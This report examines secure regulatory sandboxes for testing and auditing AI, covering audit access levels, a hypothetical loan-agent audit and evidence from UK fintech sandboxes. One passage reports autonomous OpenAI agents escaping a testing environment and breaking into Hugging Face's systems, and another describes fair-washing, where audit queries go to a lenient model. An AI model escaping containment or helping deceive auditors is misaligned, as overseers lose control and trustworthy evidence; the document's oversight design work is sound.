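# Secure regulatory sandboxes for testing and auditing AI: what they require and how to pay for them

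## What a regulatory sandbox is and what it must protect

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which firms test a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. The idea comes from finance, where start-ups have used such programmes to try out payment services and automated investment advice on small numbers of customers. Governments now use sandboxes for artificial intelligence too, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up. *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), a catalogue from the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank, lists 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. The count is broad, as it includes programmes that test AI alongside several other technologies and some whose organisers never use the word "sandbox".

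Testing AI raises difficulties that testing a payment app mostly does not. To examine an AI system properly, a regulator may need to inspect what the developer guards as its most valuable property, feed the system records about real people, and test it with questions that stop being useful once the developer has seen them. A system that can act by itself may also do damage during the test. Handling these problems takes more than a set of rules, but it is easy to miss how much more because people use the word "sandbox" for three different things.

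### Three things called a sandbox

Regulators usually use the term "regulatory sandbox" to mean a legal programme. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) drew up the model, and its *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) describes a "safe space" where businesses can try out products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". A firm in such a programme receives a document, which may be a restricted licence, a waiver of some rule, written guidance on how a rule applies, or a letter promising no enforcement action over the test.

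Data scientists more often use "sandbox" to mean a testing environment, which is the computers, data and tools on which they test a system. Security engineers use it to mean an isolated computer. Isolation is technical separation that keeps a system under test from reaching anything outside its testing environment. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) traces the regulators' term to the enclosed environments in which programmers try out code without affecting the wider system.

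The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* uses the Datasphere Initiative's division of sandboxes into three types. In a regulatory sandbox, regulators work with innovators to test a product under supervision. An operational sandbox is a testing environment where participants can host and use data under controlled conditions. A hybrid sandbox does both. Of the 90 AI sandboxes in the catalogue, 49 are regulatory, 23 operational and 18 hybrid. The Datasphere Initiative suspects that the catalogue misses many operational sandboxes because companies and public bodies tend to run them internally without publicity.

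Isolation is not part of this classification. An operational sandbox could be a shared cloud account with useful datasets and an open internet connection. Someone who knows only that a country has an AI sandbox therefore cannot tell whether an AI system could get out of it.

Access to a testing environment does not give a firm legal permission. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox*, which the OECD classes as a hybrid, admitted nineteen firms to its 2026 intake and gives them access until 31 December. The FCA designed it for firms that are still working out what they can do with AI, and warns that taking part does not indicate approval or authorisation of any product. The FCA's original sandbox does give firms permission, but they use their own computers.

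### Where the idea came from

In 2014 the UK's finance minister asked the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, for a report on financial technology. Walport's *FinTech Futures*, published in March 2015, proposed that firms pilot products on real customers much as drug companies run clinical trials, with ethical approval, an agreed protocol, a provisional licence and close oversight. That month's Budget gave the FCA the job of building such a system, according to *Science advice driving innovation* (2025), a government case study. The sandbox opened in June 2016 (FCA, *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, 2017), and the government considers it the first financial regulatory sandbox in the world.

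Walport had asked for tests "in virtual and real situations". The FCA's sandbox provides only the real tests, in which firms deal with actual customers in the live market, in limited volumes. The FCA also sketched a "virtual sandbox" in which firms could test on public or shared data without entering the market, but it thought industry could set that up itself, and it noted that a regulator might then have less oversight of the testing.

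The founding example deliberately had no isolation, because it was meant to involve real customers. It protected them through small scale, disclosure and compensation. The financial sandboxes of the past decade were legal programmes, so their record is only indirect evidence of whether anyone can run a secure testing environment for AI.

### Guidance and audit

Firms apply voluntarily to the FCA's sandbox and must show, among other things, that their product is new and promises some benefit to consumers. The FCA then assigns a case officer, who helps design the test. The firm and the regulator agree on safeguards, including an exit plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. At the end, the firm submits a final report and decides whether to launch. This process is a form of guidance, normally given before the product reaches the wider market.

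In an audit, someone other than the developer examines a system against stated criteria. This can happen after launch, when the developer has customers and revenue to lose, and the developer may not want it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the companies with the most capable models, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word, and judge the top two not yet feasible. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

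Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can inspect the model's weights and internal computations or run analyses on them. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Papers define "grey-box" access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for a limited view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each word of an answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, instructions and records of actions around a model, but not to its internals. A regulator that asked for grey-box access could get either, so it would do better to list the items it wants.

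According to *AI Forensics*, an outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has black-box access and gets further only if the company cooperates. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes the same limit for outside researchers, while companies' own teams may see everything. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that black-box testing cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the result depends on which techniques the tester uses to draw out the behaviour being tested.

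Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite trade secrets and private information as reasons companies refuse to give more access. They add that even black-box access can let an outsider work out features of a model, extract some of its training data or train an imitation on its answers.

They also describe an investigation conducted on OpenAI's terms. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Their seven questions were settled in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report. California's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because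 the reporting duty covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents".

Guidance can still work on terms like these, because a firm that wants advice gets worse advice if it withholds information. But an audit on such terms can confirm or refute only what the company agreed to discuss. To do better, a regulator needs the legal power to choose its own questions, demand the relevant model and publish its findings.

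A regulator with the power to make a company open its model has more to guard, because thieves might get at the model through the regulator, and the company never volunteered for that risk. Security worries firms even when taking part is optional. The Datasphere Initiative lists it, along with intellectual property, confidentiality and liability, among the concerns that deter them from regulatory and hybrid sandboxes. A company that distrusts the regulator's security will stay out if it can. If it is compelled to take part, it may well go to court, and weak security would give it a decent argument.

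### A loan agent under test

Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to handle personal loans. An agent is software in which an AI model takes actions as well as producing text. This one reads the application, asks for missing documents, looks up the applicant's credit record, makes a decision and sends the money. The lender wrote the agent's instructions and its lending policy, but it rents the underlying model from a developer.

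The case is invented, but firms are already testing something similar. *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that Barclays, Experian and Lloyds are among the firms in an FCA testing scheme whose uses include credit scoring insights and payments by AI agents. *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (Cheng, 2026) reports that 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners are to test 36 uses of agents there.

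Before launch, the lender might voluntarily take its agent to the regulator. The two could borrow a safeguard from the FCA's 2015 plan, which described giving automated investment advice to a limited number of consumers and having human advisers review it before any transaction. A few hundred applicants would agree to take part, and an underwriter would approve each loan before money moved. This arrangement needs no special computers, because the model stays where it is, the applicants' records stay with the lender, and the regulator reads reports and asks questions.

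Now suppose the agent has been in service for a year, and complaints suggest that it refuses applicants from one ethnic group more often than others with the same finances. The regulator opens an audit and writes made-up applications that are identical except for the applicant's ethnic group. It then measures what Goyal and colleagues call the demographic parity gap, the absolute difference between the agent's average decisions for the two groups. If the agent approves 64 per cent of one group and 56 per cent of the other, the gap is 8 percentage points.

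The regulator needs to send enough applications to detect that gap. With 50 independent applications per group and approval rates near 60 per cent, the standard error of the measured gap is √(0.24/50 + 0.24/50), or about 10 percentage points, so a true gap of 8 points can't be reliably distinguished from chance. With 5,000 per group, the standard error falls to about 1 point and the gap is easy to detect. Black-box access is enough for this test, provided the lender does not limit the number of queries. Goyal and colleagues found a similar result when they trained small neural networks to estimate the gap in 1,650 simple classifiers: the amount of data and computing power mattered more than access to the classifiers' internals.

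All of that assumes honest answers. A lender that recognised the test applications could route them to a more lenient version of the agent, which auditors call fair-washing. Goyal and colleagues tested a simple form of it, in which the developer reports the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive in this case, and the layers nearest the input helped most. Their classifiers were small, and a loan agent that reads documents and writes to applicants is far more complex, so the numbers will not carry over, but the reasoning probably does. A regulator can measure discrimination from outside if it trusts the lender. Otherwise it has to examine the model's internals, after first confirming that the model it is testing is the one in service.

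The lender may be unable to help with that because it does not have the weights. In the terminology of *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a business that deploys someone else's model is a grey-box investigator. White-box access must come from the developer, who may be in another country and may never have dealt with a financial regulator.

The agent also needs something to act on during the test. If the regulator connects it to live systems, it will leave marks on real credit files and pay out real money. Four things are then at risk:

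| What needs protection | From whom | How the audit could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The regulator's staff, and thieves who break into its computers | The regulator takes a copy for white-box analysis |
| Customer data | Everyone without a need to see it, the model's developer included | The regulator replays past applications, or the model repeats records from its training |
| Test questions | The developer and the lender | The questions pass through their servers, and they tune the agent to pass |
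| The outside world | The agent | The agent reaches live payment systems, email or the internet |

Protecting a model's weights makes it harder to keep the test questions secret, and vice versa. If the model stays on the developer's machines, the questions have to be sent there, and the developer can keep them. If the regulator moves the model to its own machines, the questions stay secret but the weights leave the developer's machines. Mutual secrecy avoids this choice by hiding the tests from the developer and the weights from the tester.

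### What an audit of the loan agent requires

Guidance can manage with less, but for an audit a regulator needs all of the following.

- Access to the version of the agent in service, with enough queries to measure the effect in question, and a view of the internals wherever the firm could fake the answers.
- Secrecy in both directions between developer and tester, and for the applicants whose records go into the test.
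- Isolation strong enough to hold an agent that tries to get out, since OpenAI's agents did get out.
- Realism, so that the agent behaves in the test as it does with customers. This sits badly with isolation, because every connection that the regulator cuts makes the setting less like the real one. Small departures matter: the OECD describes a chatbot in a Singapore pilot that handled English queries safely and leaked confidential information when testers wrote in Mandarin.
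- Records of which version ran, what the testers asked and what the agent did, complete enough to settle a dispute. From these the regulator can write an exit report, its own account of what it did and learned.
- Legal authority over the lender and also over the developer behind it, including the right to publish without the firm's consent.
- Staff who can run such a test and read its results. The OECD reports that regulators often lack the technical expertise to supervise complex AI systems, and the project managers too.
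- Money for the computers, the data and the people, available before an incident makes the need obvious. Guidance programmes already struggle here, and Israel has set up a government fund to support regulators that launch AI sandboxes and to give grants to the firms that join.

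## Statistical studies of financial sandboxes

Economists who study financial sandboxes have mostly asked whether the firms in them raise more money. Fundraising is much easier to measure than what regulators learn, because commercial databases record the date and size of investments in start-ups. Two teams used such records to study the same five intakes of firms in the FCA's sandbox, and they reached different conclusions about whether the sandbox had helped the firms.

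### Before and after, with a comparison group

South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, reports that 16 firms in its sandbox attracted 136.4 billion won of new venture capital. Some of those firms would have raised money without the sandbox. To estimate how much, a researcher needs to compare them with similar firms that were not in the sandbox at the time.

In a hypothetical example, one group of firms enters a sandbox at the start of 2017 and another enters a year later. The later group's results during 2017 show how such firms fare without a sandbox.

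| Average raised per firm | 2016 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | £400,000 | £700,000 | +£300,000 |
| Late group | £350,000 | £550,000 | +£200,000 |

Both groups raised more in 2017, perhaps because investors liked financial technology that year. Subtracting the late group's rise from the early group's leaves £100,000, the estimated effect of the sandbox. This method, called difference-in-differences, works even though the early group started higher, but it assumes that both groups' fundraising would have grown by the same amount without the sandbox.

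That assumption can easily fail. Suppose the early firms expected to get in, and each delayed raising £50,000 from 2016 to 2017. Without the delay, they would have raised £450,000 in 2016 and £650,000 in 2017, a rise of £200,000, and the estimated effect would be zero. The sandbox would have only moved money from one year to the next.

The estimate also comes out too high if firms apply when their products are nearly ready, since investors would have taken more interest then anyway. The same happens if the comparison group includes rejected applicants and rejection puts investors off. The estimate comes out too low if firms tell investors about their admission before they officially enter, which raises the "before" figure, or if the sandbox also helps firms in the comparison group grow.

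### More money after entry

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, applied this method to UK data from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. By then the FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants, in five cohorts. After dropping firms with incomplete records and those belonging to large companies such as Lloyds and HSBC, they had 56 firms and 908 firm-quarters (one firm in one quarter). Firms raised money in only about 55 of these, or 6.1 per cent, which is a small number from which to draw conclusions.

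They made two comparisons. In one, they compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later, as in the example. In the other, they matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 fintechs that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive. For both they estimated an equation of this form:

y = β × Post + γ × (X × Post) + firm effect + quarter effect + error

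Here y is either the logarithm of the money a firm raised in a quarter or an indicator of whether it raised any. Post is 0 before the firm enters the sandbox and 1 afterwards. X is the firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. The firm effect controls for whatever is constant about a firm, and the quarter effect for whatever affected all firms at once. β is the estimated effect of entry.

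Cornelli and colleagues report that firms raised about 15 per cent more after entry in both comparisons. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the usual 6.1 per cent. The gain peaked within a year and disappeared after about two years. By early 2022, about 75 per cent of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60 per cent of the matched firms. The chance of receiving a patent in a given quarter rose from 0.8 per cent before entry to 1.6 per cent after.

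The funding result passes one useful check, since firms had not been raising more before they entered the sandbox than the firms that would enter later. Cornelli and colleagues also tested whether the date of entry was related to a firm's characteristics and mostly found no relation, but this is weaker evidence because they had only about eleven firms per cohort. Firms in the second and third cohorts were 26 and 30 percentage points more likely than those in the first to have revenue, yet those differences were not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that entry was not random.

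The results on survival and patents deserve less confidence. A firm had to be operating to enter the sandbox, but the matching criteria don't require the comparison firm to have survived until the same date. That alone could produce some of the gap in survival. Patent offices usually take years to grant a patent, so many of the patents granted soon after a firm entered the sandbox are probably for work it did before entering.

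### The 15 per cent is not really a percentage

Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues used the logarithm of 1 plus the amount raised. Unlike a change in an ordinary logarithm, a change in this one does not approximate a percentage change when there are so many zeros, and its size depends on the unit of money. If a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, the logged amount rises by 13.8 when amounts are measured in dollars and by 0.01 when they are measured in hundreds of millions of dollars.

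They seem to have counted in hundreds of millions of dollars. In their summary statistics, the largest amount is $387 million and the largest logged value is 1.583, which equals ln(1 + 3.87). The logged amount averages only 0.029 across their sample, so an increase of 0.15 is about five times the average. Their $700,000 figure has the same flaw, because they calculated it by applying the 15 per cent to the average amount raised.

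This problem does not change the direction of the effect, which is also positive in statistical models designed for data with many zeros. The 3.1-point rise in the chance of raising money is the better number to quote because it doesn't depend on a logarithm.

### Why admission might attract investors

Cornelli and colleagues suggest that the sandbox reassures investors who know little about a firm and lowers the firm's cost of dealing with regulation. The funding gain from entering the sandbox was about a third as large for firms at least four years old as for younger firms. It was about twice as large for venture capital deals as for other deals. It was also larger for funding from foreign and first-time investors, who presumably knew the firms least.

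The evidence on regulatory cost is more limited. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained about half as much as the others, which makes sense if part of the benefit is free legal guidance from the FCA's case officers.

It is less clear what reassures the investors. They might value the FCA's supervision, or they might treat admission as a stamp of approval, which Cornelli and colleagues do not rule out. Cornelli and colleagues think the larger effect on foreign and first-time investors points to something beyond a general signal. But a stamp of approval would also matter most to people who know least about a firm, so this pattern fits both explanations. The timing suggests that the stamp of approval matters. Funding was already higher in the first quarter after entry, when investors could know that the FCA had chosen the firm but not how its six-month test would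 turn out.

### Better firms, or firms made better

In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) tried to separate the effect of choosing good firms from the effect of helping them. They took young firms from the same five cohorts and paired each with one randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. Their equation has one term for whether the sandbox ever admitted a firm, which captures "screening", and another for the period after entry, which captures "momentum".

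They found some evidence of screening. Sandbox firms averaged about 22 employees, against 11 for their counterparts, and were 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in a given quarter. They found no significant momentum in assets, liabilities, employees or fundraising in this comparison. In the raw figures, sandbox firms raised money in 19.6 per cent of quarters before entry and 16.2 per cent after.

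Screening here means that better firms may be more likely to apply, that the FCA may pick the better applicants, or both. The data can't separate the two, and either would make sandbox firms look successful even if the programme did nothing for them.

| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the fundraising analysis | 56 | 38 |
| Compared with | Later entrants, or 158 matched fintechs | 38 matched high-growth start-ups |
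| Share of quarters in which sandbox firms raised money | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Change in that share after entry | +3.1 points | −1.4 points, not significant |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The figures Hellmann and colleagues give imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −8 to +6 points around their estimate of −1.4, which includes the +3.1 that Cornelli and colleagues found. With 38 sandbox firms, Hellmann and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size. When they dropped the matched firms and compared sandbox firms only with each other, the estimate for fundraising was slightly positive but still not significant, and there was weak evidence of growth in employee numbers.

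Differences in method probably explain some of the remaining gap. Cornelli and colleagues compare each firm with its own past. Hellmann and colleagues do not include a separate term for each firm, so their averages before and after entry can cover somewhat different mixes of firms. Their comparison firms are also a high benchmark, because receiving an equity investment is one way to enter the database of high-growth companies.

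Hellmann and colleagues point to the X × Post term in Cornelli and colleagues' equation. With that term included, β is the effect for a firm whose characteristics are all coded zero, meaning a brand new firm outside London without a male chief executive. Centring the variables first would avoid this, but Cornelli and colleagues do not mention doing so. Since younger firms gained more, β may well overstate the effect on a typical participant.

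Admission to a sandbox probably helped some young firms raise money for a year or two. It is unclear how much of their success came from the sandbox and how much from being the kind of firm that gets admitted.

### Firms outside the sandbox

Hellmann and colleagues also looked at start-ups that never entered the sandbox but were in the same industries as firms that did. After a firm entered, the number of new high-growth companies in its industry was about 9 per cent higher two quarters later, and the number of companies raising money was about 4 per cent higher after a year. They attribute this to imitation, because once the FCA has accepted a practice, such as letting investors certify themselves through an online quiz, other founders know the regulator is likely to accept it again.

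They call this strong evidence, which seems overstated. They ran 18 tests, for entry and for fundraising at nine points in time, and three were significant at the 10 per cent level or better. Chance alone would produce about two. The result for new companies after two quarters is harder to attribute to chance, but another possible explanation is that the FCA was admitting firms from industries that were about to grow rapidly.

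If the spillover is real, it also matters for the study by Cornelli and colleagues, who had to assume that one firm's entry does not affect another firm's funding. They defend this by noting that sandbox firms take too small a share of UK venture capital to leave others short of funding, but that argument doesn't cover imitation. Imitation would have benefited their comparison firms too, so the true effect of the sandbox would be larger than they estimated.

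### Comparisons between countries

Goo and Heo (2020), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry*, compared nine countries that had adopted sandboxes with nine that had not. In the adopting countries, total venture investment in fintech rose by 37.7 per cent on average and the average investment by 86.4 per cent, both significantly more than in the other group. The number of investments did not rise significantly. The extra money therefore seems to have gone into bigger deals, which fits poorly with the idea that sandboxes help more small firms enter the market. Eighteen countries is a very small sample for a regression, and the comparison group includes the United States and China, whose fintech markets could have changed differently for many other reasons.

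The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published another cross-country study, *Funding for fintechs*. Cornelli and colleagues cite it as finding that fundraising surged after countries set up sandboxes, and they describe the results as correlations. A government that creates a sandbox is often also promoting fintech in other ways, and country-level figures can't easily separate the sandbox's effect from the effects of those other efforts.

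Countries also use the word "sandbox" for different things. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) counts sandboxes in only 11 of 30 European jurisdictions, and separates programmes for supervised live testing from advice schemes and legal exemptions. A study that records only whether a country has a sandbox therefore averages across different kinds of scheme.

Yu and Cho (2025) studied a related policy, zones that the government had picked for fintech pilots, using 26,746 yearly observations of listed Chinese companies. They measured innovation by counting digital keywords in annual reports, and found 0.82 more keywords per thousand words in the reports of companies in the zones. This is a poor measure of innovation, however large the sample, because companies in a zone for digital finance have an obvious reason to write more about digital finance.

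### Consumers and regulators

None of these studies measures whether customers of sandbox firms were harmed. Cornelli and colleagues say the sandbox was too young for them to evaluate its effects on consumers or financial stability. The law professor Hilary Allen centres her criticism on this gap. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), she argues that the available evidence shows that participating firms benefited, but not whether anyone else did or whether regulation improved.

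The closest evidence on harm is a legal case study by Doug Sarro, reported by Allen, of Canadian regulators who used sandboxes to oversee cryptocurrency trading platforms. Sarro found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar securities risk or had already hurt consumers badly enough to attract public attention. They also kept platforms on special sandbox terms long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows that a regulator can supervise a product closely and still miss its dangers.

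There is hardly any data on regulatory learning, although the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2022) treats regulatory outcomes as a separate part of any evaluation. One of the few counts comes from South Korea. Smart City Korea's *What has changed in our daily life in the regulatory sandbox* reports that more than 600 projects in all sectors received special treatment over three years, and that 129 of them, about one in five, led to changes in the rules. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how many of those rules would have changed anyway, or whether the new ones are better.

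Selection distorts learning as well as funding. Allen points out that regulators learn nothing from a voluntary sandbox about firms that comply with the existing rules without help, or firms that claim the rules don't apply to them.

### Carrying the results over to AI

Writers on AI policy already use these findings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) repeats the 15 and 50 per cent figures to argue that regulation need not come at the expense of innovation. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the evidence more carefully, as a correlation in a field with little empirical research.

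The funding result might carry over to a small company selling an AI product in a regulated market, such as a start-up that makes the loan agent from the previous section. Its investors would have the same doubts about an unfamiliar product and unclear rules. The result has little bearing on the large developers whose models such companies rent, because Cornelli and colleagues found no gain for firms belonging to large companies and, as Allen notes, AI companies have attracted enormous sums without sandboxes.

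The studies provide almost no evidence about audits. They cover only firms that volunteered, and the outcomes they measure don't show whether a test caught a dangerous product, whether the firm's secrets were safe, or whether the regulator's judgment was right. A sandbox with worthless tests could still increase its participants' funding if investors trusted the regulator's choice of firms. That would be bad for AI, because investors would fund systems on the basis of tests that provided very little information about them.

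Regulators setting up AI sandboxes could make better studies possible at little cost. The FCA does not publish the names of firms it rejects, so researchers can't compare them with the firms it accepts. A programme with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then follow both the firms it admits and those it turns away, recording complaints and incidents as well as funding. To test its own audits, a regulator could have some systems prepared with known faults and count how many of those faults its staff find.

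## Financial regulators' own records and interviews with firms

The funding studies treat a firm's time in a sandbox as a single event and measure what happened afterwards. The best sources on how a test runs and what goes wrong in it are the FCA's own reports and a set of interviews in which firms described the programme to an outside researcher.

### From application to exit

A firm that applies to the FCA's sandbox must have a new product that could benefit consumers, and it must do financial business in the UK or support a firm that does. It must also need the sandbox to test the product and be ready to start.

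Most of the start-ups that the FCA accepted in the first year had no licence to serve customers, so it most often used restricted authorisation. Under this arrangement, the firm meets licensing requirements in proportion to its test and may do only as much business as its testing plan allows. The other tools suit narrower problems. The FCA can waive one of its own rules for the firm, or give individual guidance on how it interprets a rule written without such a product in mind. It can also issue a no-enforcement letter, promising not to discipline the firm over the test as long as the firm keeps to the agreed plan. The letter does not protect the firm from customers' claims.

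The FCA applies some safeguards to every test and tailors others to the product being tested. Its report on the sandbox's first year describes a firm that promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95 per cent of its value, interest-free. If several homes had failed to sell at once, the firm would have owed a lot of money, so the FCA made it hold more capital than the rules required. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. Others had to undergo penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a firm's systems.

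One safeguard comes close to what an AI agent would need. A firm wanted to automate financial advice from start to finish, with customers receiving a report immediately after filling in a questionnaire. The FCA allowed this, but the firm had to tell customers not to act on the report until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. A qualified adviser checked the report in the meantime, so the firm could test the whole automated process without removing human review. This works because financial advice can wait, and it would be harder to use with an agent that customers want because it acts at once.

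The firm's final report is its own account of the test and does not replace an exit report by the regulator.

### The first year's figures

| Stage, first two cohorts | Firms |
|---|---|
| Applied | 146 |
| Accepted | 50 |
| Tested, or still testing in October 2017 | 41 |

The nine accepted firms that never tested had reasons such as failing to reach an agreement with a partner they needed. In the first cohort, 75 per cent of firms completed their tests. About 90 per cent of those were continuing towards a wider launch, and at least 40 per cent received investment during or after the test. The FCA took these results as an early sign of success.

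The 90 per cent figure leaves out firms that did not finish. About two-thirds of all firms accepted into the first cohort were heading for launch (0.75 × 0.90), and some of those may not have launched. If about half of the 50 accepted firms were in the first cohort, the 40 per cent of finishing firms that found investors comes to only seven or eight firms, some of which would have found investors anyway.

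A larger problem is that the FCA evaluated its own programme, partly using feedback from firms that depended on the FCA for a licence. It counts firms that went on towards launch as successes, along with the third or so of first-cohort firms that substantially changed their business model. It also counts a firm that shut down its test for lack of customers, because the exit plan had worked. Each of these can be a good outcome, but counting them all as successes makes failure hard to detect. The FCA gives no count of complaints or of customers who lost money. It does say that it was too early to draw definite conclusions about competition.

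The report contains one result with a proper comparison. A large firm and a technology company tested a product that moved spare money into savings, and customers who used it saved significantly more than a control group of similar customers. This is decent evidence that the product works, and it shows that a sandbox test can produce such evidence when someone plans for it.

Nine years later, the FCA still has no comparison group for the sandbox as a whole. *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (FCA, 2026) reports that around 71 per cent of past sandbox firms were still active in September 2026. The figure is preliminary, and the FCA is still working out whether those firms kept selling the products they had tested.

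### What firms told an outside researcher

Lauren Fahy's Utrecht University dissertation, *Regulator reputation and the successful governance of innovation* (2022), draws on an analysis of the FCA's publications on the sandbox, interviews with 21 fintech firms and questionnaires from 32. Fifteen of the 21 interviewed firms had taken part in the sandbox. All 21 were small or medium-sized, so the interviews don't show how large banks see the sandbox.

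Most of the firms agreed that the sandbox made testing cheaper. But some had taken the phrase "safe space" literally and were surprised by how many rules still applied. The FCA could not exempt anyone from UK or European financial law, and it had no authority over tax or privacy. Several firms said the sandbox was no faster or easier than ordinary authorisation, which contradicts the FCA's claim that it saves time and money. Neither claim is based on measured times. The FCA could settle this from its own files by comparing how long similar firms took to get a full licence with and without the sandbox.

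More than half of the interviewed firms said they mainly wanted the test to show whether they could sell their product legally, not whether the technology worked. In the questionnaire, a third of firms gave legal compliance as a reason for applying, twice as many as gave cheaper or quicker authorisation. Some firms were held back by too little regulation, because they didn't want to build a product until they knew which rules would cover it.

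Much of the useful work took place before the test, while firms and the FCA discussed the application and the testing plan. Several firms discovered at this stage that their design would trigger complicated requirements, and changed it. One founder had misdescribed the company's product in the application, and later realised that the FCA would never have considered the kind of product described.

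The firms also did most of the legal work. FCA staff rarely gave definitive answers, so firms wrote their own test plans and risk registers and explained the technology to the staff. Fahy sees a danger of regulatory capture, because companies end up drafting the standards that the regulator will later hold them to. The interviews show how this could happen, but they do not show that any standard was too weak. The danger is probably greater with AI, because the gap between what the developer and the regulator know about the product is wider.

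Fahy's dissertation also warns against "pseudo-experiments." A sandbox test involves a few volunteer firms, usually without a control group, and its results may not hold for the rest of the market. The FCA has nonetheless cited its sandbox experience when explaining its policy on cryptoassets. Outsiders can't easily check the lessons the FCA drew, because firms that fail have no duty to explain publicly what went wrong.

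Another worry is "riskwashing", making a product look safe through a superficial assessment. Some firms reported that acceptance alone, before any test, changed how banks and investors treated them. One firm took a hesitant insurer to meet the FCA, and the insurer then agreed to go ahead. Fahy found no sign that the FCA's checks were shallower than its usual ones, and concluded that the study can neither confirm nor refute the charge of riskwashing. Still, the firms' accounts fit the finding that funding was already higher in the first quarter after entry.

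Several firms complained that the FCA had staffed later cohorts with more junior officers, who knew less law and had less authority to make decisions. Some of these firms had only heard this from other firms. If it's true, it matters more than most details of a sandbox's design, because advice is the main thing the FCA provides.

### What permission could not provide

The FCA is more open about the obstacles firms faced than about its own shortcomings. The most serious obstacle was getting a bank account. Banks turned away sandbox firms, especially those that used distributed ledgers (the kind of shared database behind cryptocurrencies) or wanted to become payment institutions. The FCA saw "what appear to be blanket refusals" and inconsistent decisions within the same bank. A firm without an account might be unable to meet the conditions for a licence, so a bank could keep it out of a test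 that the regulator was willing to allow.

Small firms also struggled to attract customers, and those with a large partner did better. Most firms that wanted to be insurers could not meet the entry requirements, even for a small test, and had to sell policies underwritten by an established insurer. Others needed customers' transaction records, which banks held but often had no formal way to share. One firm spent so long connecting its software to financial institutions that it could not finish within the test period.

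A regulator's permission doesn't oblige anyone else to cooperate, and an AI sandbox would face the same limit. The FCA could license the lender behind the loan agent to run a trial, but this would not make the model's developer give access to its weights or the credit agency supply realistic records. FCA staff sometimes introduced firms to possible partners, and the FCA eventually decided to provide data and tools itself.

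### The digital sandbox

The FCA first hoped that industry would build a shared testing environment. In 2017, at its request, the trade body Innovate Finance consulted on the idea and drew up a blueprint. Companies liked the idea, but nobody built the environment. The FCA's *Supporting innovation in financial services* (2021) attributes this to the start-up costs and to benefits that would have been spread over many parties.

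In 2020 the FCA and the City of London Corporation, the local authority for London's financial district, ran a pilot. They chose 28 organisations from 94 applications and gave them eleven weeks to develop early versions of products that dealt with fraud, vulnerable customers or finance for small businesses. Participants got data, mentors, a place to write and run code, and a marketplace of other companies' software to connect to. Regulators could watch the work in progress from what the FCA called an observation deck.

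The data were synthetic, generated to have the statistical properties of real records. The FCA's lawyers had concluded that it lacked a sufficient legal basis for sharing large volumes of real personal data. Removing names would not have solved the problem, because someone might still identify people by combining the records with other data. So the FCA brought together more than 100 volunteers for three weeks. Industry specialists described how fraudsters and customers behave, and data scientists wrote programs that simulated people behaving that way and generated records of their activity. They also used pairs of machine learning models, one generating records and the other trained to distinguish them from real ones. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, repeatedly compared the results with real data.

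Participants valued the synthetic data more than anything else in the pilot, and also thought it had the most room for improvement. They wanted finer detail and better links between datasets, so that the same invented person would appear consistently in, say, the bank records and the credit file. Without these links, the loan agent could not work, because it would look up an applicant's credit record and find nothing or someone else's.

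The FCA reports that 84 per cent of participants said the pilot had sped up their product development, by 18 to 24 months in the most favourable estimate. That estimate is a founder's guess about how long development would have taken without the eleven-week programme, though a saving of that size is possible. The evidence behind the report as a whole is better than that for the regulatory sandbox's first year. The FCA used entry and exit surveys, interviews, records of how people used the platform, and an independent evaluation. It also reported that the software marketplace and coding tools added little, that the mentors were inconsistent, and that some participants barely benefited because the data were not realistic enough.

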